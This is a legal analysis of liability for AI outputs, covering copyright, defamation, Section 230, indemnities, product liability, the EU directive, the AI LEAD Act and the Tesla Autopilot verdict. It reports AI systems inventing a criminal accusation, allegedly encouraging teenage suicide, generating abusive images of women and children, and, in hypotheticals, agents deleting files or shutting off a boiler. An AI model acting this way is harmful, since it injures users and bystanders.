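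Users cannot always provoke a model into copying text. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), an expert for a group of authors used prompts designed to extract memorized text, but no model produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks from their books, as Taylor Wessing reports. Meta had trained its models not to repeat such text. A user can extract only what the model has retained and the developer has failed to block, so even a provoked copy depends partly on the developer's choices. If the Munich court's exception removes all responsibility from the developer once a user takes control, it accounts poorly for those choices.

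In the Suno case the court also considered US law, because Suno had trained its model in the United States. It thought Suno would also be a direct infringer under US law, if that law applied to the outputs. American courts don't have to follow that opinion.

### Liability for what users do

Even if the user does the copying, US law may still hold the developer liable for contributing to the infringement. Courts had often found contributory liability when a company knew of the infringement and contributed materially to it. In April 2025, a judge used this kind of reasoning to let the *Times* pursue OpenAI over copying by ChatGPT's users.

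*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) has made such claims much harder. Some customers of Cox, an internet provider, downloaded music illegally. Sony and other copyright owners argued that Cox had not policed its customers properly or cut off the offenders, and a jury awarded them $1 billion.

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox, an internet provider. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026) explains that seven justices held a company liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, as shown by inducing the infringement or providing a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. SCOTUSblog reports that the Court found no evidence that Cox promoted infringement in its marketing and considerable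 evidence that it discouraged infringement. Internet access also has many uses besides infringement. The other two justices agreed with the result but would have left more room for holding a provider liable. The law professor Ochoa concludes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority seems to have rejected the old standard of knowledge plus material contribution.

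A general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses, and developers' terms usually forbid infringement. So if the user made the copy, the developer will probably avoid contributory liability unless it advertised its product as a way to get protected songs or characters. A service that existed mainly to remake hit records would be more likely to be liable.

Cox carried files between other people, while an AI developer supplies the content. That difference is a reason to treat the developer as the copier, but it does not show that the developer intended anyone to infringe. After *Cox*, the outcome of a case over AI outputs depends much more on volitional conduct, meaning whose actions caused the copying. A developer that persuades the court that its users make the copies may face no copyright liability for the outputs. The copyright owner would then have to pursue individual users, many of whom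 have little money.

A company can still be vicariously liable for copyright infringement if it can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. The Supreme Court did not review this question in *Cox* because the appeals court had already rejected vicarious liability, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Developers are better placed than internet providers to supervise, since they can filter what their models produce. Proving direct profit would be harder when customers pay the same subscription whether they infringe or not.

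### Who is speaking when a chatbot lies

American developers have another possible defense against claims over false or abusive content. Section 230, part of a 1996 statute, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people defamed on social media generally have to sue the person who wrote the post. The immunity does not cover copyright claims, and a service loses it if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content.

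The test for this comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people who were looking for someone to share a home. It made them state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to filter listings. It also had a box for additional comments, where some people wrote discriminatory things of their own. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held that a site helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". The site had no immunity for the questions and the filtering, because it had built the alleged discrimination into them. It kept its immunity for the comments box. (The site won in the end, when the court decided in 2012 that the housing law did not cover the choice of a roommate.)

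This material contribution test shares a phrase with the old copyright standard, but its purpose is to identify who added the unlawful part. If a user types a false accusation and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the user supplied everything that makes it defamatory. If the user asks who somebody is and the model invents a criminal record, the falsehood came from the model. The length of the user's input doesn't matter much, since the user in the first example might have typed ten words and received a polished page.

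A developer could argue that its model only recombines what other people have written. That defense may be fair when a chatbot accurately summarizes a false newspaper article, but it is weak when the chatbot makes an accusation no one else has made, because no other person provided the information. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 immunity would not cover text an AI system writes itself.

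However, losing immunity does not make a developer liable, as *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) shows. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group and asked for a summary. ChatGPT produced one in which Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

The judge ruled for OpenAI, finding that Riehl could not reasonably have taken the summary as fact because OpenAI warned its users about errors, ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link, and he had material from the real lawsuit to check against. He soon discovered that the accusation was false and never published it. The judge also found that Walters had not shown fault, since OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors, and that he had no damages to recover.

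None of this made Riehl the author of the false statement, but OpenAI won partly because of what he knew and did after reading it, a kind of user input separate from the prompt. Someone who reads a false statement about a stranger and has nothing to check it against is in a different position. In June 2026, a German court considered such statements when it held Google liable for false AI summaries shown with its search results.

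Google argued that users can check the summaries and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Bruce Schneier, a security expert, agrees with the court. He argues that ordinary search results direct people to other publishers' words, but an AI summary rewrites them, as a newspaper article might.

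The defendants in the Georgia and German cases made almost the same excuse, but the courts reached opposite results, partly because the facts differed. ChatGPT gave its false answer to one skeptical journalist, while Google shows its summaries to many people who typed a few words and may not read further. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because one of its summaries wrongly identified him as a sex offender. The people who searched for him contributed only his name, so it is hard to see how they could share the blame.

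### When the user asks for something abusive

Users contributed much more in the dispute over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In early January 2026, people were asking Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs that others had posted. Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed Grok, wrote that users who made illegal content with it would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. xAI restricted the feature after regulators in several countries objected.

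The comparison with uploading leaves out Grok's part in making the images. An uploaded picture is finished before the platform receives it, whereas here the users chose the victim and asked for the abuse, and Grok drew the body. Under *Roommates.com*, xAI could argue that an image editor is a neutral tool, like the comments box in that case. But an ordinary image editor leaves the drawing to the user, and a chatbot's developer also decides which requests the chatbot will refuse.

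Because a service can be responsible for content "in part", a court can find that both the user and the developer created the picture. The user is plainly to blame, but that does not weaken the case against xAI. The Munich exception would probably work differently if a court applied it here. A request to undress somebody is a very clear provocation, so control might pass to the user, and the developer would then not be to blame for a picture its own model generated.

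### Indemnities in developers' contracts

Businesses hesitated to use AI because they did not know who would pay for infringing output. The large providers responded by offering copyright indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims and to pay any judgment. Google made a similar promise in October and OpenAI in November.

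All three promises have exclusions that depend on what the user did. Microsoft required customers to leave its filters on and not to try to generate infringing material. Google excluded customers who intentionally used the output to infringe others' rights. OpenAI's business terms went further, excluding customers who knew or should have known that the output was infringing, who had switched off or ignored safety features, or who had no right to use the material in their prompts.

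These exclusions are similar to the distinction that the Munich court drew. The provider is responsible for what an ordinary prompt produces, and the customer for output they deliberately sought. But "should have known" can also apply to output the customer did not provoke. A shop owner who asks only for "a cheerful mouse" and gets a picture of a well-known cartoon mouse could lose the indemnity by publishing it.

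The photographer can still sue the shop, so an indemnity only determines whether the shop or the provider ends up paying. People on free or personal plans usually have no indemnity, although they are the least able to afford a lawsuit, and some terms put the cost on them. Midjourney's terms have required users who knowingly infringe to repay what the infringement costs the company. Copyright indemnities also don't cover defamation, so the owner would have to bear the rival shop's claim alone.

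### Who answers for the shop's advertisements

In step 1, the owner dictates the words and layout. If the text includes another company's slogan or a lie about the rival shop, the owner supplied everything unlawful in it. The owner is the copier under *Cablevision* and would have control under the Munich test. The developer added nothing unlawful, so it should keep its Section 230 immunity from the defamation claim. An indemnity would probably not help the owner, because the infringing material came from the owner's instructions.

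In step 2, the owner asks for "a cheerful advertisement for raincoats, with a dog" and publishes the result, which contains a near copy of the photographer's corgi. Generating the picture and publishing it are separate acts. The Munich court would probably hold the developer liable for generating it if the model had memorized the photograph. In the United States, that question is open. But the owner chose to publish the advertisement and is liable for doing so, even without having known about the photograph. So the photographer can sue the owner in the United States, and the owner can ask the developer to pay if the shop subscribes to a business plan with an indemnity.

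Suppose the advertisement also falsely claims that the rival sells used raincoats as new. The model produced this claim on its own, so the developer would have trouble claiming immunity. But the developer showed the claim only to the owner, who could have checked it before showing it to the town. After *Walters*, the rival has a better case against the owner than against the developer. An American owner in step 2 may therefore have no copyright in the picture and still be liable for most of what is wrong with it.

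A prompt's wording can matter more than its length. If the owner had asked for "a copy of that famous corgi photo", the prompt would have been about as short, but the owner would have chosen the work to copy. The developer would then have a much stronger defense in both countries, and the indemnity would no longer apply.

In step 3, the owner tells an agent to "increase sales" and never sees the advertisement before it appears. The owner didn't choose the corgi or decide to publish the advertisement, so it is hard to say the owner pressed the button in the sense of *Cablevision*. The developer can say that it didn't select this picture or advertisement either. Each has a reasonable defense to direct infringement in the United States, and *Cox* makes it hard to hold the developer liable for helping the owner.

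The photographer seems to have a better chance under the Munich approach, because the instruction is even more open than GEMA's questions. But the court relied on the fact that OpenAI both trained its models and offered them to the public. If an advertising platform runs another company's model, the developer chose the training data, while the platform gave the agent the means to publish. The German rulings do not settle how to divide the blame between them.

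The rival shop may have a stronger claim against the platform in step 3 than it would over an ordinary advertisement. Section 230 normally protects a platform from liability for what advertisers write, but here the platform's own system wrote the false statement. The rival would still have to show that the platform was at fault. It could also sue the owner, who would reply that the agent published the statement without seeking approval. That defense depends on whether the law treats the agent's acts as the owner's.

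## Defective products and careless users

When an AI system injures someone or damages their property, the victim may sue the developer under products liability law. In the United States, the victim must show that the system is a product, that its design or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the harm. The developer can argue in defense that the user misused the product, modified it or was careless. All three defenses depend on something the user did, so they are much weaker when the user does very little.

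### Is an AI system a product?

American courts traditionally treated software as a service, which often ruled out strict liability, according to Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith. *Operational Agency* quotes an influential summary of US law that defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". A chatbot isn't tangible, and most of what it produces is language.

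Courts have been reluctant to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia sued its publisher and lost. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known case in which a judge has treated a chatbot app as a product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. The company replied that its app was a service and that the chatbots' words were protected speech.

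In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech.

The line between design and ideas is hard to draw for a chatbot. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design. A habit of flattering the user comes from the developer's training, but the user sees it only as words. The line should be clearer for AI agents, because an agent that deletes a customer's files or turns off a heater is not expressing an idea.

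The case ended before anyone tested the evidence or a jury decided whether the app was defective. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy's report for CNN. Other judges are free to disagree with the earlier ruling.

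### Design defects and warnings

In many states, a design is defective if the manufacturer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. In California, victims can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

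These rules apply to *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine brought in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself in April 2025. Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents say it encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. Their *Complaint* (2025) includes claims for design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

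The Raines object to features that they say kept Adam talking, such as the model's memory of earlier conversations, its human-sounding sympathy and its tendency to agree with him. They say OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

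The comparison with copyright helps the Raines because it suggests that a safer design was available and that OpenAI was already using it elsewhere. But unlike refusing to print a song, breaking off a conversation with a suicidal teenager might do harm. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot that keeps talking and recommends a crisis line is safer than one that goes silent. The jury would probably need expert evidence to decide which design is safer.

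OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In many courts, a victim can't use a later improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, because companies might then hesitate to improve their products. California does not apply that rule to strict liability claims, so the Raines may be able to present the controls as an alternative design that OpenAI could have offered sooner.

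A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. Warnings cost little to add, and they helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim. But a warning is useful only if somebody reads it in time to act, and an agent's user may be asleep when the agent makes a mistake. Under US law, a manufacturer is generally expected to remove a danger where it reasonably can, rather than just warn about it. This expectation should become more important as users supervise their agents less.

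### Did the defect cause the harm?

Courts traditionally regarded suicide as the victim's own act, which broke the chain of causation between the defendant's wrong and the death. Many now make exceptions, for instance when the defendant's conduct made the suicide foreseeable. OpenAI can point out that Adam talked to other people and read other sources, and that ChatGPT's only information about his life came from what he typed. His parents have to persuade a jury that he would probably have lived if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT differently.

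Causation is even harder to prove when a user attacks someone else. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

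Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and two lawsuits over the deaths show how a user's legal position differs from a third party's. A case in California state court is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and one in federal court is about whether it contributed to his suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). The alleged defects are much the same in both. But OpenAI can blame Soelberg's estate for his actions, and it can't blame his mother, who had no part in the conversations.

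### Blaming the user

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and attributed it at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. The company said he had broken its terms of use, which require a parent's consent for users under 18 and prohibit using the service for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

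A misuse defense succeeds only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse. People open paint tins with screwdrivers, so a toolmaker should expect it, even if the packaging warns against it. OpenAI's terms may therefore hurt its case as well as help it. A company that prohibits conversations about self-harm has evidently foreseen them, and it surely knew that teenagers use ChatGPT without asking their parents. Deliberately bypassing a safeguard is a better example of misuse, but even that is foreseeable if many users do it and the safeguard is easy to bypass.

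A developer has little basis for claiming misuse when the user only states a goal. A shop owner who tells an agent to "increase sales" is using it as its developer intended. If the agent then does something dangerous, the owner did not choose that action. People buy agents so that they do not have to supervise them. A developer that advertises this benefit can hardly call unsupervised use unforeseeable, even if a clause tells users to supervise the agent at all times.

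A manufacturer can raise substantial modification as a defense when someone else has changed its product. If a factory removes the safety guard from a press and a worker loses a finger, the manufacturer can blame the factory. An ordinary prompt doesn't modify an AI model in this sense, any more than driving a car modifies the engine. Deployers are more exposed to this defense because they may retrain a model on their own data, connect it to new tools or remove limits that the developer set. So when the defense works, it will usually move blame from the developer to the deployer rather than to the user.

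An agent that learns from its work complicates this defense. If it notices that its user always approves discounts and begins giving them without asking, the developer might say that the user changed the product. The user could reply that the developer built it to change, and that nobody told the user what the agent was learning.

Comparative fault is the most durable of the three defenses as user input shrinks, because a user can be careless by doing nothing. A driver who stops watching the road may bear most of the fault even when the car was defective, as a Florida jury found in a 2025 verdict against Tesla.

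US courts do not generally blame buyers for failing to search for hidden defects, since people may assume that a new product is reasonably safe. They are much more willing to blame someone who knows of a danger and uses the product anyway. A user who watches every step is more likely to learn of a danger than one who watches nothing, so doing less can protect the user from blame, unless a reasonable person would have kept watch.

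### Can a developer guard against every use?

Developers of general-purpose systems have a serious argument against all this. Like knives, their systems have many uses, and nobody expects a knife maker to prevent every harmful one. Developers also can't test every request that hundreds of millions of people might make. A question about lethal doses may come from a nurse, a novelist or somebody in danger, and a model that refuses all three is less useful to the first two. The developer can only guess at the purpose of a request, which the user knows.

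The reply is that the law requires a developer to foresee the general kind of harm, not the particular victim or sequence of events. Developers already test their models for particular dangers and publish rules about them. A knife maker loses sight of a knife after selling it, but a chatbot usually runs on computers the developer controls. The developer can therefore detect at least some dangerous conversations and change the product the next day.

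This reply is convincing for self-harm, which everyone in the industry knows about. With agents, a lot depends on how broadly a court describes the risk, and judges have no formula for deciding that. Perhaps no one could have predicted that an agent asked to tidy a mailbox would delete a family's only copies of their photographs, so this narrow description favors the developer. A broader description, that an agent with permission to delete things would eventually delete the wrong ones, favors the family because that was easy to predict.

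*Operational Agency* proposes to avoid arguments about predictions by having courts examine the agent's safety architecture (its limits and safeguards) as evidence of how much care the humans behind it took. In the mailbox example, the court would check whether the agent had to ask before deleting anything permanently. One advantage is that a court can establish whether such a check existed without deciding what anyone foresaw. But someone would still have to decide which checks a reasonable developer includes, and each check makes the agent a little slower and more annoying to use.

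Developers also have some protection even when the harm was foreseeable. In states that require a reasonable alternative design, the victim must identify one that would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost. A developer that has done what it reasonably could is not liable for a design defect.

### From chatbots to agents

Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer wrote a great many messages to the systems they used, and the harm came about through their own decisions. *Garcia* shows that a claim can survive an early challenge even when the user was so involved, but it gives little indication of how a jury would treat an agent that acts while its user is elsewhere.

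Suing over such an agent might be easier in some ways. The agent causes the damage directly, so the developer cannot blame a human decision that came between the defect and the harm. A child's age or state of mind would also not matter if an agent flooded a building. But the victim may have only a log of technical steps and a mistake that nobody had seen before, while the families in the chatbot cases can point to long transcripts and a danger that every developer knew about.

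*Raine* will not settle these questions soon. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge took over. By late July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The judge was only beginning to plan litigation that could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

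### A burst pipe

A simpler accident shows how much each party's share of the damages can change when a user does less. A shop owner uses an AI agent to cut heating costs. A heating company, the deployer, has connected the agent to the shop's boiler. One freezing weekend the agent turns the boiler off, and a pipe bursts, ruining $60,000 of the shop's stock and $40,000 of belongings in the apartment below. The jury finds that the agent was defective because it could turn off the boiler's frost protection, and that the heating company was careless because it never tested the agent in cold weather.

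In the first version, the owner directs the agent closely. The agent recommends leaving the heating on low, but the owner reads the recommendation and orders it to turn everything off. The jury might assign 80% of the fault to the owner, 15% to the developer and 5% to the heating company. In the second version, the owner types "cut my heating bill" and goes away for the weekend. The agent decides to turn the boiler off and sends one alert, which the owner misses. The jury might now assign 15% to the owner, 60% to the developer and 25% to the heating company.

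| | Owner steers closely | Owner only sets a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Owner recovers for the stock | $12,000 of $60,000 | $51,000 of $60,000 |
| Tenant recovers | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Owner bears in total | $80,000 | $15,000 |
| Developer pays in total | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| Heating company pays in total | $5,000 | $25,000 |

These totals assume that everyone can pay and that the state lets victims recover damages even when they are mostly to blame. In a state that doesn't, the owner in the first version would recover nothing and bear $92,000. The tenant, who did nothing wrong, is entitled to $40,000 in both versions. But if each defendant owes only its own share, the tenant has to collect $32,000 from the owner in the first version and only $6,000 in the second. A tenant whose landlord or neighbor has little money may therefore be better off when an agent made the decision, because companies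 that can pay bear more of the blame.

The percentages are invented, and in the second version a jury could also find that the agent was reasonably safe and that nobody was careless, which would leave the tenant with the loss. (Some state bills would make people strictly liable for what AI agents do, without proof of a defect.)

### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, settles that software, including AI systems, is a product, and holds manufacturers strictly liable for defects. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.

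Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. Under the directive's preamble, this includes some misuse, such as lapses of concentration and the predictable behavior of children. An argument like OpenAI's, that a 16-year-old broke the terms of use, would probably be weaker in Europe. A manufacturer also can't use its terms to exclude or limit its liability to the victim.

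A product remains under its manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can send updates. Covington (2025) explains that the manufacturer is liable for defects that arise during that time, including a failure to supply security updates. Many AI developers update their systems constantly, so they could remain responsible for as long as people use those systems. This is a large change from the idea that a manufacturer is responsible only for defects present when the product left the factory.

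Under the directive, courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after it is sold. According to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. So the developer of the agent that learned on its own to give discounts could not simply blame the user's habits. If learning changes a product substantially, the preamble treats it as newly placed on the market when the change occurs.

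Victims of AI systems may find it almost impossible to prove what went wrong inside a model, so the directive allows courts to presume some of it. Covington lists three main situations:

- The court may presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.
- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect, the court may presume that the one caused the other.
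- If the victim faces excessive technical difficulty even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence, the court may presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the victim shows they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut all of these. The third is the most useful for AI, because it may apply when even experts can't trace an answer or an action back to its cause. It might not be needed if an agent turned off the heating in a frost, since that might qualify as an obvious malfunction.

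In most countries, manufacturers are not liable for defects that no one could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available. AI developers may often rely on this defense, since their models regularly behave in ways they did not expect. Under the directive, the relevant knowledge includes what becomes known while the product is still under the manufacturer's control, so the defense may no longer apply once researchers describe the problem. Germany is keeping the defense, while Finland has never allowed it and plans to continue without it.

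A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim's own fault contributed to the damage, but not because a third person was also at fault. In the burst pipe case, the tenant could therefore claim the whole loss from the developer, even if the shop owner had been reckless, and leave the developer to pursue the owner. The owner could not claim for the ruined stock under the directive, which does not cover property used exclusively for business.

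The directive also leaves out purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear any losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent. The directive doesn't help a customer whose agent sends money to the wrong person, because the customer has suffered no injury or property damage. It wouldn't help the rival shop defamed by an AI-written advertisement either. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parliament's centrist parties were divided the same month over whether to bring back separate EU rules on AI liability, which the European Commission had withdrawn.

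The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026, and twelve other states had prepared drafts, according to Reed Smith. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Januschewsky (2026) complains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria had published a draft, but its government still had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Until a country passes its new law, victims there will mostly have to rely on the old one, because a directive does not by itself bind private companies.

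### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have proposed a similar law in the US Senate, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025). It would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about the product. Developers would also be strictly liable for a system that was unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

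The bill treats "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, along with the choice of training data. A developer could not defend itself by saying that it never designed the behavior that caused the harm. But it would not necessarily be liable, because victims who claim careless design would normally still have to show that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it.

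The bill's "deployers" include anyone who uses an AI system for personal or commercial purposes, so the term covers users as well as businesses that offer the system to others. A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, function or design and that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated.

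A use that the developer intended can't be either. If the developer doesn't state an intended use, the court would infer one from the market and how the developer distributed the system. This rule favors the owner who types "cut my heating bill" or "increase sales", since almost any ordinary task is an intended use of a general-purpose agent. The owner was careless at most, and carelessness isn't intentional misuse. According to the sponsors' summary, Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so a state court could perhaps still hold the owner negligent.

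Deployers would be liable in place of a developer that is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer is in court and able to pay, a judge would have to dismiss the claims against a deployer who had neither modified nor misused the system. If both contributed to the harm, each could be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct." This wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally covers the whole loss, not a portion.

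The bill covers financial and reputational harm, unlike the European directive, so it might help the rival shop. It would also stop developers from using their terms to limit liability unreasonably. Under one of its rules on evidence, courts could infer a defect from the kind of accident that "ordinarily" results from one. Lanphear, who also criticizes the bill's breadth, argues that this rule makes sense for an exploding bottle but doubts it would work for AI, because what a large model ordinarily does depends on its training data, safeguards, setting and prompt.

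Lanphear thinks the bill is unlikely to pass as written. The senators introduced it on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the same day. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, still listed it as "Introduced" in August 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

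## Driving automation and the move of blame from driver to manufacturer

Carmakers have automated driving gradually, so lawmakers and juries have already had to decide when blame should shift away from the driver. Britain has passed statutes that shift much of the blame to a company once the car really drives itself. In the United States, juries have mostly had to decide case by case, as one did after a Tesla killed a woman in Florida.

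### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Drive, with some help |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road and be ready to act at any moment |
| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions | Take over when the car asks |
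| 4 | Drives itself in some conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

The important dividing line for blame is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer and brake by itself for an hour, but the person at the wheel is still the driver and must supervise throughout. At Level 3, that person may look away until the car signals them to take over, and a Level 4 car may have nobody in it.

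The levels of driving automation describe what the person in the car is supposed to do, which can differ from what they actually do. A driver in a Level 2 car and a passenger in a Level 4 car can both do nothing during a journey, but the law will treat them quite differently because the driver still has a duty to supervise. This complicates the simple hypothesis that blame passes to the developer as user input shrinks.

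### A dropped phone in Key Largo

Tesla's Autopilot was a Level 2 system in 2019, when George McGee bought a Model S that he thought would help with the 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), on April 25 of that year McGee was a few miles from home on an unlit two-lane road, with Autopilot on. The system limited its cruise control to 45 miles per hour on such roads, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. About a minute before he crashed, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

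Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck a young couple who had stopped to look at the stars. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that stopping at signs was his job and that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet. But he also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

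Autopilot shuts off if a driver ignores too many reminders to pay attention, and McGee had caused 23 of these "strikeouts" in three months. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the final trip he had already caused one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

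Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla after settling separately with McGee. They argued that a safer car would have blocked Autopilot on that road, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The first point was perhaps their best, because Tesla wrote in its manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet McGee could use it on a county road with a stop sign at the end.

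Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial because the driver, McGee, had admitted fault. She threw out two of the four claims but left the main ones, defective design and failure to warn, for the jury. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports her reasoning that McGee's admission did not make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to prevent the collision.

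### How 33% of the fault became $243 million

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million, and the court multiplied that figure by Tesla's share:

| | Total loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Both | $129 million | $42.57 million |

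Tesla does not owe McGee's 67% share, which comes to $86.43 million. McGee had settled and was no longer a defendant, so the victims can get only what he paid in the settlement.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The court did not reduce these by McGee's share of the blame, so Tesla owes about $243 million in all, although the jury found it responsible for a third of the harm.

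The jury may have been punishing Tesla for its handling of crash data as well as for the car's design. Michigan Public (2025) reports that a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs found crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having. In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that the judge had found no bad faith in how it handled the data, and that the subject had distracted the jury from the car.

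It mattered a great deal that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. If McGee had sued, a finding that he was 67% at fault would have left him with nothing in most states. Marquette's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. The same defect can therefore cost a manufacturer nothing or hundreds of millions of dollars, depending on whether the victim was the driver or a bystander.

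### Tesla's appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla on July 9. The appeal was still pending that month.

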